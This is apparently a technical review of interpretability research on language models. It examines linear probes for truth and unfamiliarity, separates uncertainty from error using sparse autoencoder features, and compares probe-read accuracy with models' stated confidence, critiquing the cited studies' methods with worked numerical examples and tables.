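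Even the raw scores might not behave as the table suggests. The three datasets contain no disputed claims like the one about Pluto, and the definitions have no name for a statement that passes both thresholds. The is-true probe also trains with false statements as negative examples, so signs of falsehood lower its score. A disputed statement could easily get two middling scores instead of two high ones.

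### Whether true and false point in opposite directions

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as two ends of one axis, which would make the is-true and is-false directions exact opposites. They compared the directions using the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors spans. Two exact opposites have an effective rank of 1, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length have 2. The average was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the three-way probe trained on last tokens.

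Two directions with an effective rank of 1.93 can be 30 degrees away from perpendicular, although the value is close to the 2 that perpendicular directions of equal length would give. Under the usual definition, based on the entropy of the singular values, two directions of equal length have an effective rank of 1.93 when their cosine similarity is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees.

The training method could also produce this angle by itself. Suppose that truth does lie on one axis, with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and that neither statements lie off to the side at (0, 1.73), equally far from both. The is-true direction, found by subtracting the average of the other two groups, is (1.5, −0.87), and the is-false direction is (−1.5, −0.87). Their cosine similarity is

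(−2.25 + 0.75) / (2.25 + 0.75) = −0.5

This gives an effective rank of 1.93, although truth and falsehood are exact opposites in the example. Both directions tilt because each has to point away from the neither group. sAwMIL adds another tilt by treating the tokens before the claim is complete as negative examples for both probes, so both directions partly encode "the claim is now complete". This could be why its directions are less opposed than those of the last-token probe. The geometry is therefore weak evidence about how models represent falsehood. A better test would fit the true and false directions without neither statements or early tokens among the negative examples.

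### An invented name or a lack of support

Linear probes can separate "neither" statements from the rest. But the is-neither probe may detect only that an invented name is unfamiliar, and the model may never represent how much support the claim has.

The data make it hard to rule out that the is-neither probe simply detects strange names. Both names in a neither statement are invented, so the probe is trained to respond on tokens that are part of made-up words, such as "Marbate". The researchers also removed real drugs and diseases whose names don't occur in common text collections, which makes the true and false statements more familiar. Success on the other two datasets doesn't settle the question, because their invented names came from the same kind of generator and a detector of strange names would also transfer to them. The training and test data also have some overlap, because the researchers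 kept each pair of city and country in one split, but not each city. The 219 invented cities appear in 876 affirmative statements, about four each.

The labels for real statements can also be wrong for a particular model. "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" is labelled "true" because a drug database supports it. A 3-billion-parameter model may well have learned nothing about PR-104, in which case the statement should count as "neither" by the paper's own definition. But the is-neither probe is trained to reject it. Every such statement pushes the probe towards detecting invented names rather than a lack of support. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements are only substitutes for real gaps in knowledge, and suggest checking them against more natural examples, such as facts from after the training cutoff.

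### Features for known and unknown names

Some evidence suggests that models respond to more than odd spelling. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if a model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then analyzed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some directions were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The directions that best separated the two did so for all four types of entity and appeared in the middle layers.

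The unknown-entity direction responded to "Wilson Brown", a made-up player with an ordinary name. It also responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity direction responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown examples all consist of ordinary names or common English words, so strange letter sequences can't explain these responses. On the titles of 283 songs released after the training cutoff, the unknown-entity directions were active more often and the known-entity directions less often, as expected if they track what the model has learned.

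The models also use this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced them only slightly, though in one case it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown. The mechanism seems to involve some attention heads in later layers that normally fetch facts from an entity's name. These heads attended to the name less when the researchers added the unknown-entity direction. The effects on refusals were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

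An is-neither probe could therefore be detecting something more useful than odd spelling. But these directions apply to names rather than to claims. A model that recognises LeBron James may not know what he had for breakfast on a particular day, and recognising his name does not support any answer.

Ferrando and colleagues found another direction that may better reflect uncertainty about a specific question. They looked at activations of the chat version of Gemma 2B just before it answered, leaving out the questions it refused. One direction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was most active on passages about undisclosed or unknown matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Unfamiliarity with a name and uncertainty about an answer may therefore be separate features, but the searches for them used different models and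 token positions, so they don't show that the features are separate within one model.

### Fictional places as another kind of neither statement

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) separated familiarity from real-world truth by adding fictional statements to the same three datasets. One such statement is "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." The city is from a television cartoon and does not exist, but it probably appears many times in a model's training data.

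Across 16 models, the activations for invented statements were fairly close to those for real statements, while the activations for fictional statements were further away. This is evidence against one signal shared by all neither statements, since such a signal might be expected to give fictional and invented statements similar activations. It is also evidence that invented names don't produce wildly abnormal activations. The result is weaker evidence about the is-neither probe, because the researchers compared activations over all of their entries, which topic and style strongly affect, while a probe needs only one direction in which two groups differ.

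They then measured how much each kind of statement disturbs a truth probe. They trained sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else, moved one group of "neither" statements into the "true" class, and trained it again. The table shows the share of actually true statements that the first probe accepted and the second rejected. As a control, they did the same with random vectors that matched the overall distribution of the activations.

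| Group moved into the "true" class | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fictional | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content destabilises a model's truth judgements more than familiar content does. Differences in group size complicate this conclusion. The word dataset has 3,500 invented statements and 2,448 fictional ones. It has only 2,469 real true statements, so the invented statements made up most of the "true" class once they were added to it. The city dataset has 1,752 invented statements but only 700 fictional ones, and random vectors destabilised the judgements there nearly as much as the invented statements did.

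They also tried a version without probes, in which they put 100 invented or fictional statements into the prompt and asked the model whether a real statement was correct. For cities, the model stopped accepting 36.3% of the true statements after the invented context and 26.1% after the fictional one. For medicines and words, the two percentages differed by only about three points. They did not test a list of 100 unrelated statements, so much of the change may come from simply having a long list in the prompt.

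More importantly, fictional statements count as "neither" because of a fact about the world, while the statement about Staakess counts as "neither" because the model lacks the knowledge to judge it. The model has plenty of support for Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific, so that statement should arguably count as true under Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition, which refers only to the model's knowledge. The probes of Ying and colleagues did treat claims about Frodo much like other truths. A third class that mixed the two kinds of statement would no longer measure knowledge confidence.

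### Separating familiarity from support

To tell a familiarity signal from a support signal, a test needs statements where the two disagree.

| Statement | Familiar names? | Support for a verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Denver is in the United States. | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. | No | No |
| The number of bicycles in Denver is even. | Yes | No |
| The city of Staakess is a city. | No | Yes |

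The datasets behind sAwMIL contain mostly the first two kinds of statement, for which a probe that reads familiarity and one that reads support would give the same output. On the third kind, a probe that reads lack of support should output "neither", while one that reads familiarity should not. These outputs should be reversed on the fourth kind. Statements about news events from after the training cutoff, as in TYMES, are a more natural version of the third kind, as long as they concern people and places the model already knows.

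Until a probe passes a test like this, its "neither" score is best described as a measure of unfamiliarity. That is still useful, because a model that doesn't recognise a name is unlikely to have reliable information about it. But the score wouldn't detect when a model is guessing about an obscure detail of a famous person's life.

### How knowledge affects the truth direction

Vicidomini used only real facts and asked whether truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less. The study compared two scores at each model's best layer. One used a single axis, the direction along which true-minus-false differences vary most. The other came from a full linear probe, which can combine information from all directions. A larger gap between their AUROCs means more of the truth signal lies off the axis.

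The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest that knowledge affects how readable truth is:

| Facts | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of familiar facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of facts from CounterFact, and both scores were much lower there than on the familiar facts, but the gap barely grew. It became large only when the data mixed two datasets, which suggests that the number of dimensions depends more on the variety of the data than on missing knowledge.

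Vicidomini then compared 14 small models and now claims that, within each model family, the gap shrinks as knowledge grows, but that its overall level differs between families. The paper's figures only partly support this. Between the two Llama 3.2 models, the gap falls from 0.141 to 0.118 as the share of known facts rises from 36% to 42%. But the larger Granite model knows more facts than the smaller one (34% against 26%) and has a slightly larger gap (0.150 against 0.144). In the Gemma family, the instruction-tuned model knows slightly less than the base model and has a far smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). Across all 14 models, the correlation between the share of known facts and the gap is only about −0.1.

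Vicidomini also proposes taking two readings from one axis. The side on which a statement falls indicates whether it is true, and how cleanly true and false statements separate indicates how well the model knows the material. Separation can only be measured across a set of statements, not for a single statement about, say, an obscure town. The method can therefore show that a model is weak on a subject, but not which of its judgments on that subject lack support.

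## Separating uncertainty from error with crossed examples

Language models are usually less certain when they are wrong. A probe trained to detect errors can therefore score well by detecting uncertainty, and a probe trained on uncertainty will seem to detect errors. To tell uncertainty and error apart, researchers need examples of all four combinations: certain and right, certain and wrong, uncertain and right, and uncertain and wrong.

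All four occur in practice. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three models questions about company filings from the FinQA dataset, then sampled eight more answers to each to measure certainty. An answer counted as certain if all eight agreed with it.

| Model | Certain, right | Certain, wrong | Uncertain, right | Uncertain, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% |
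| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% |

Between 15% and 23% of the certain answers were wrong, compared with roughly 54% to 65% of the uncertain ones. Confident errors may also become a larger share of all errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that as models decline to answer more often, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones.

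### How an unbalanced sample mixes the two

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers with these invented counts:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 600 | 50 |
| Uncertain | 50 | 300 |

A probe that reads only uncertainty, and labels every uncertain answer as wrong, classifies 600 + 300 = 900 answers correctly. It misses all 50 certain errors, even though its overall score makes it look like a good error detector. With 250 answers in each cell, the same probe would classify only half the answers correctly.

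The imbalance also distorts a probe that could have read error directly. Let the first entry of an activation be 1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones, and the second entry be 3 for uncertain answers and −3 for certain ones. The second entry averages 2.14 over the wrong answers and −2.54 over the right ones, so the difference of means is (2, 4.68), which points mostly along uncertainty. This direction gives a certain, wrong answer a score of 2 × 1 + 4.68 × (−3) = −12 and an uncertain, right answer a score of +12, so it ranks the right answer as more likely to be an error. With equal numbers of examples in all four combinations, the second entry averages 0 over both right and wrong answers, and the direction is (2, 0). Adding negated statements to a truth probe's training data works in the same way.

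Making the cells equal in size would leave only 200 of the 1,000 answers. A researcher can instead keep all the answers and give more weight to those in the small cells. Either way, certainty still varies somewhat within each cell, because "certain" covers a range. Ahdritz and colleagues reduced this variation by keeping only tokens whose entropy fell in a narrow band.

Another option is to train the probe on all the answers and then test it only on those the model was certain about. When Wang did this, the probes had AUROCs of 0.77 for Qwen, 0.70 for Llama and 0.76 for Gemma. The best single measure from each model's output, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, scored between 0.55 and 0.62. The probes therefore captured some information about errors that the output measures did not.

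A probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights scored 0.625 on a smaller set of questions, apparently by using surface features of the text, so 0.70 is less impressive than it seems. Eight samples can also agree even when the model is uncertain. Probes that read the activation before the model had written anything scored between 0.70 and 0.73. There is no answer to check at that point, so these probes may be detecting how hard the question is.

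### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe gives one direction per label. A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions, which researchers can then test one by one. It is a small network that takes an activation h, converts it into a much longer list of numbers z, and tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b) + c) and ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here W_enc, b and c are learned, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry zᵢ is the strength of one feature, and dᵢ is that feature's direction. A common training objective is to minimise

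|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. If only features 12 and 305 are active, with strengths 2 and 0.5, then ĥ = b + 2d₁₂ + 0.5d₃₀₅. Each feature is meant to stand for one concept, whereas a single entry of h usually responds to many unrelated things.

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses published autoencoders, one for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The Llama autoencoders turn 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, and the Gemma ones turn 3,584 into 16,384.

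### Three groups of features

The researchers gave both models the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in the MMLU test set, using half to find features and half to check them. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of each model's probabilities for the four options, which can range from 0 to ln 4, or 1.39 nats. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as certain and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

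They then made two comparisons for each feature, each holding one factor fixed:

- Uncertain right answers against certain right answers, to find features related to uncertainty.
- Certain wrong answers against certain right answers, to find features related to error.

A feature passed a comparison if it was more active in the uncertain or wrong group, with p < 0.05 on a rank-based test.

| Group | Comparisons passed | Llama | Gemma |
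|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty features | Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Error features | Error only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed features | Both | 102 | 934 |

Patel and colleagues suppressed the features to test their effects. They set a feature to zero at the last token, which subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation and leaves the rest unchanged, and then let the model finish its computation. They tested up to five features per layer from each group, choosing those with the largest differences between the compared answers.

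Suppressing one uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer cut accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, and suppressing the most damaging one in Gemma cut it by 8.7. The paper calls the uncertainty features "functionally essential", which is too strong for the group as a whole. Of the 160 features tested in Llama, 63 could be suppressed individually without lowering accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together barely changed accuracy, though it reduced entropy by 0.38 nats.

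Removing error features changed accuracy very little on average. In Llama, 68% of the 137 tested had almost no effect, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma, 42% of 195 had no effect, and the average change was −0.01 points. However, the error features were weaker to begin with. None differed between the compared groups by as much as 0.8 standard deviations, while some uncertainty features differed by more than six. Removing a weaker feature would be expected to have a smaller effect.

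The researchers first suppressed each mixed feature alone and kept only those whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. They then suppressed the kept features together on the second half of the questions. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features that had passed the same screen.

| Suppressed features | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
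|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Suppressing the same features also raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points on two other tests, a science exam and a reading comprehension test. Patel and colleagues conclude that mixed features are harmful, but their result covers only the mixed features that passed the screen (55 of 102 in Llama). When they screened for lower entropy alone, 86 features passed, and suppressing them cut Llama's accuracy by 10.8 points, so the mixed group also contains features that Llama's accuracy depends on. Gemma's gain of 0.2 points is only about 14 questions out of 7,000.

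The suppression also probably did not make Llama more useful. Its entropy fell by 75%, but it was hardly more accurate and still got 37% of the questions wrong, so its users would have less warning of its mistakes.

### How pure the error features are

The groups depend heavily on the cutoff between certain and uncertain. When the researchers replaced the outer quarters with a split at the median, only 7.5% of Llama's error features and 16.4% of Gemma's stayed in their group. More of the uncertainty features stayed (38.7% and 61.1%), and mixed features were the most stable (90.2% and 63.1%). Most of the error features that moved became mixed features.

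We would expect this if many error features had been mixed all along. A median split uses every question, so the groups are about twice as large and can reveal weaker differences. Failing a significance test doesn't show that a difference is absent. A feature with p = 0.04 in the error comparison and p = 0.06 in the uncertainty comparison counts as a pure error feature, although the evidence for the two effects is almost equally strong.

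Patel and colleagues argue that the suppression results still hold because the features they suppressed came from the stricter split and were therefore the most clearly separated. This is a fair defence of the measurements, but it doesn't establish that the suppressed features represent only error, and they say themselves that "pure" refers only to the two comparisons.

Features that seem mixed could also be tracking only uncertainty. Wrong answers in the "certain" quarter probably have slightly higher entropy than right ones, so an uncertainty feature could pass the error comparison too. Matching the right and wrong answers on entropy would help rule this out.

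The researchers also never used the uncertain, wrong answers. If a feature really represents error, it should be more active on those than on uncertain right answers. One could test this by fitting each feature's activity to all four cells at once:

activity = a + b·wrong + c·uncertain + d·(wrong × uncertain)

Here "wrong" and "uncertain" are each 1 or 0. An error feature would have a clearly positive b, a c close to zero, and, if it works equally well at both levels of certainty, a d close to zero. The size of c, with its margin of error, would be much better evidence of purity than a test that fails to detect an effect of uncertainty.

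Some features may also have passed the error comparison by chance, because Patel and colleagues tested thousands of them without correcting for the number of tests. Of every 1,000 features unrelated to error, between 25 and 50 would pass by luck. Cho and colleagues corrected for this in one layer of GPT-2 and found that only 307 of 24,576 features correlated with correctness. Each explained less than 6% of the variance, while a linear probe explained over 35%.

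The design doesn't control for question difficulty either. If algebra is hard for a model and geography is easy, its confident right answers will contain more geography and the other cells more algebra. A feature that responds to equations could pass both comparisons without representing uncertainty or error. The best remedy is to compare answers to the same question. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues' prompts could supply such pairs, because they turn some of a model's right answers into confident wrong ones.

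Other results suggest that information about confident errors is spread over many features. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on up to 1,000 features at a time in two small Gemma 3 models. The classifiers separated confident wrong answers from confident right ones with an average AUROC of 0.74, whereas the error features of Patel and colleagues stayed near chance. Changing one feature at a time rarely corrected a wrong answer. Even features selected for their likely influence corrected only 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features.

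It is therefore not very surprising that suppressing error features had little effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how a feature's activity varies with a model's behaviour doesn't in general determine the effect of changing the feature.

### Abstaining with three mixed features

Mixed features may still help decide when not to trust an answer. Patel and colleagues trained a logistic regression on just three of them, all from layer 18 of Llama, to predict whether Llama's answer was right. They then accepted only answers whose predicted chance of being right was above a threshold.

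| Method | Questions answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 61.9% |
| "I don't know" as a fifth option | 91.2% | 63.7% |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| Threshold of 0.6 | 52.8% | 81.3% |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 42.8% | 86.6% |

Accuracy rises from 62% to 81% when the model answers 53% of the questions. At a similar share of questions answered, the three features were only 2.3 points ahead of letting the model choose "I don't know". The gap looks much larger without this adjustment because the model rarely chose that option.

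Output entropy would be a tougher comparison. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.805, slightly better than the 0.787 of the three features, so a threshold on entropy would probably have given similar results. The features are available halfway through the model's layers, which could save some computation. But the result doesn't show that the features contain information about correctness beyond uncertainty. Showing that would require them to improve predictions among answers with the same entropy.

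### Errors that resemble knowledge

Some confident errors may be hard to detect because the model produces them in the same way as right answers. For example, "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is false, but Obama is strongly associated with Chicago. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated such errors from ones without a strong association. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. If the prediction changed more than it did for the average right answer, they called the error "associated".

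In Llama 3, existing detection methods separated unassociated errors from right answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the result is true. Part of the overlap between associated errors and right answers comes from the definition of associated errors, which picks out the errors that most resemble right answers. However, the two groups also responded alike when the researchers disturbed other parts of the computation.

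The cells are unbalanced here too, this time in recall rather than certainty. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 84% were unassociated, so a detector could do well on errors overall by reading recall alone. Recall is closer to knowledge confidence than to truth, so researchers who want separate readings of all three quantities would also need to vary recall, for example by including many false statements about famous people.

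The probes that Wang tested did considerably better on confident errors, but on a different task. The models read their figures from a document, and their most common confident errors were miscalculations. An arithmetic error may leave traces that a false association doesn't.

### Correctness probes and semantic entropy

Common misconceptions are a good source of errors that models make with certainty. Cho and colleagues compared their correctness probes with semantic entropy on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Across four models, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60, while the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94. In one analysis, semantic entropy averaged 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, so wrong answers were more uncertain, but not by enough to identify them. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

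The advantage nearly disappeared on ordinary questions, although the comparison there was with a different measure, P(True), which is the probability a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2-7B, using the rule based on distances to the average activations for right and wrong answers instead of a trained probe.

| Questions | P(True) | Distance rule |
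|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| School science | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Fact-checking | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Common sense | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Cho and colleagues did not run semantic entropy on the last three datasets, so we don't know whether it would also have caught up.

Their probes also had an easier task than semantic entropy did. They read right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, while semantic entropy comes from text the model generates. When the researchers applied the distance rule to Qwen2-7B's own answers to common-sense questions, the rule's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.69. So the probes' lead on misconceptions might be smaller in actual use.

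### An earlier explanation based on calibration

If a probe beats a model's own answers, one might conclude that the model knows the truth and says something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this idea on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used yes-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK), each with two possible answers. For GPT-J, the accuracies were:

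| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Linear probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

They then sorted the examples by how confident the probe and the model each were. If the model knew the truth but said something else, the probe would often be confidently right when the model was confidently wrong. Such cases were rare except on CREAK, where the model's own answers were no better than guessing. The researchers thought a better prompt might have changed the pattern there.

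Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. Answers that a probe gave a 70% chance of being right were right about 70% of the time, while the models were often overconfident. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and a probe gives the right one 0.55. The probe is correct where the model is not, but its slight preference for the right answer is little evidence of firm hidden knowledge.

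The weighted average did better than the probe alone in four of six cases, so the models' answers contained some information that the probes lacked. The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After fine-tuning on labelled answers, GPT-2 XL beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Some of the original gap was therefore probably due to the probes' training on labelled examples.

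## Separating the chance of being right from stated confidence

When asked how likely they are to be right, models usually give a number that is too high, and it may not come from the information that a correctness probe reads. If the number were accurate, the probe would be unnecessary. If a model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, probes could report both, and a large gap between them would be a useful warning.

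### Two probes and three prompts

Miao and Ungar tried to measure both quantities in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families on questions about mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. In one prompt, they asked only for an answer. In another, they asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and told the model not to solve the problem. In a joint prompt, they asked for the confidence first and then the solution.

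They estimated the chance of being right by sampling 50 answers to each question and taking the share that were correct. If the true chance is 50%, this estimate is typically off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 16 for ten samples. They then trained a ridge regression, a linear probe that predicts a number and penalises large weights, to predict this estimate from the activation at the end of the answer-only prompt. A second ridge probe predicted stated confidence from activations under the confidence-only prompt.

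In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy across test questions (R² = 0.55), and the stated-confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Both quantities can therefore be read from the model's activations. But the accuracy probe reads the activation before the model answers, so it can only estimate how hard the question is.

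The cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes a good estimate of its chance of being right in one direction but produces its stated confidence from another. In their view, the model is overconfident because its stated confidence doesn't use that estimate.

### What a cosine near zero can show

The cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 entries, so the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of about √(1/3,584), or 0.017. A cosine of 0.04 is 2.4 times as large, roughly the largest we would expect from 28 random pairs, one for each layer of the model.

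Noise can produce such a value even if the true directions overlap. Suppose that only a share f of a fitted direction's squared length lies along the direction it should have found, and the rest is noise from limited training data. Then, roughly,

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(f₁ f₂)

With f = 0.1 for both probes, a true cosine of 0.4 would be measured as 0.04. Two accuracy probes trained on separate halves of the questions have a true cosine of 1, so their measured cosine would give an estimate of f. If it were 0.1, a measured cosine of 0.04 between accuracy and stated confidence would mean considerable overlap.

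The two probes also read activations from different prompts. Poulis and colleagues found that changing the prompt can make two truth directions almost perpendicular, so the difference in prompts alone could explain the result.

Miao and Ungar also compared directions within a single prompt, this time using differences of means. Under the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence reached +0.26 at layer 21. Under the joint prompt, it reached −0.63 at layer 15.

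The same activations can give perpendicular or nearly parallel directions, depending on the method. In the earlier example, where the entries had variances 9 and 1, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have perpendicular weights. A difference of means multiplies each weight by the variance of its entry. This gives the directions (9, 1) and (9, −1), whose cosine is (81 − 1)/(81 + 1) = 0.98. The covariance-weighted cosine avoids this problem by comparing the probes' scores.

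Miao and Ungar attribute the −0.63 to reasoning, which they think disrupts the model's stated confidence. This is hard to reconcile with their method, because they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning, and the joint prompt asks for the confidence before the solution. At most, the model could be preparing to solve the problem. The negative sign may also come from the labels. If a model states higher confidence on the questions it gets wrong, the two differences of means will tend to point in opposite directions, regardless of how the model represents the two quantities.

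### Comparing ten directions for each quantity

An appendix to the paper partly answers these objections. In it, Miao and Ungar read both quantities from matched activations, which should remove the problem of different prompts. They first compressed the activations to 200 dimensions that kept over 96% of the variation. For each quantity, they then trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until they had ten directions.

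The average angle between the two sets of directions ranged from 76.0 to 79.6 degrees across layers, compared with about 79.1 for random sets of the same size. This comparison has the same weakness as the cosine, because noisy estimates would also look random. The lowest angle suggests slightly more overlap than expected by chance.

The correlations between scores are more informative. Miao and Ungar combined the top five directions for each quantity into a weighted sum, choosing the weights that made the two resulting scores correlate most strongly on test questions. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, so even the best-matched scores shared only 16% of their variance (0.40²).

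They also removed all ten directions for one quantity and then probed for the other. The stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its R² without the accuracy directions, while the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the stated-confidence directions. Removing 10 of 200 dimensions at random would lower R² by about 5% if the information were spread evenly, so at some layers the stated-confidence directions carry a fair amount of information about accuracy.

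The appendix supports the claim that most of what the accuracy probe reads lies outside the directions for stated confidence, which is weaker than orthogonality. Accuracy was also harder to read in this setting. The part of R² unique to it was only 0.17 to 0.28, and a weaker probe tends to overlap less with anything else.

### Correcting stated confidence by steering

Miao and Ungar next tested whether a direction for stated confidence changes what the model states. They asked each question in 11 versions, ranging from one with a note telling the model to assume it was probably wrong to one with no note. For each question, they took the average activation when the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. They then averaged these differences over all questions.

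On mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45%. Adding the resulting vector, scaled to three quarters of the length of a typical activation, raised this to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. The effect was much smaller for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, where adding the vector raised stated confidence from 60% to 64% and subtracting it lowered confidence to 53%.

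The method compares each question only with itself, which Miao and Ungar present as a control for difficulty. But a question's estimated accuracy is the same whichever note accompanies it, so the subtraction removes any part of stated confidence that depends on difficulty and leaves the effect of telling the model to be bold or cautious. It would be surprising if the resulting direction carried much information about accuracy.

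To correct the stated confidence, they combined the accuracy probe with steering in two stages:

1. The probe predicts the chance that the model will answer the question correctly, and a correction fitted on other questions calibrates this prediction.
2. The model receives the confidence-only prompt, with just enough steering to make its average stated confidence match the probe's prediction.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping questions with similar confidence. On mathematics questions, it fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

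The experiment does not compare the steered confidence with the probe's own prediction. Steering is meant to make the model state a number the probe has already computed, so showing the user that number would be simpler and probably at least as accurate. The steered confidence is also an average of 50 generated ratings per question, whereas a user would normally see only one. The experiment does show that steering can bring stated confidence into line with a separate reading, but most of the improvement in calibration presumably comes from the probe.

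### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to commit to its answer. In the experiment, a model answers a question and, in a separate request, rates its confidence in that answer, either on a scale of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number. It later sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain. The model isn't told about this decision before it rates its confidence.

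Kumaran ran this on Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without extended reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, converted to four options, and the ten-option MMLU-Pro, which makes eight combinations of model and dataset. The main measure is the gap

AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

The median gap was +0.13 for stated confidence on the labelled scale, +0.20 for stated confidence given as a number, and only +0.02 for the probability the model gave its chosen option, after calibration on other questions. In Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, for example, labelled confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 and correctness with 0.53, while the token probability scored 0.64 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness.

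The standard prompt for the decision urges caution and warns that some questions have no correct option. A neutral version cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the median gap for labelled confidence remained, at +0.16. Four reasoning models on four datasets also had a median gap of +0.16.

### One signal with a threshold

A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence contains only an estimate of correctness. An earlier paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), modelled abstention as a soft threshold on a single confidence signal, with Gemma 27B tending to abstain below 38.6% confidence. Kumaran acknowledges that such a threshold alone would produce a gap.

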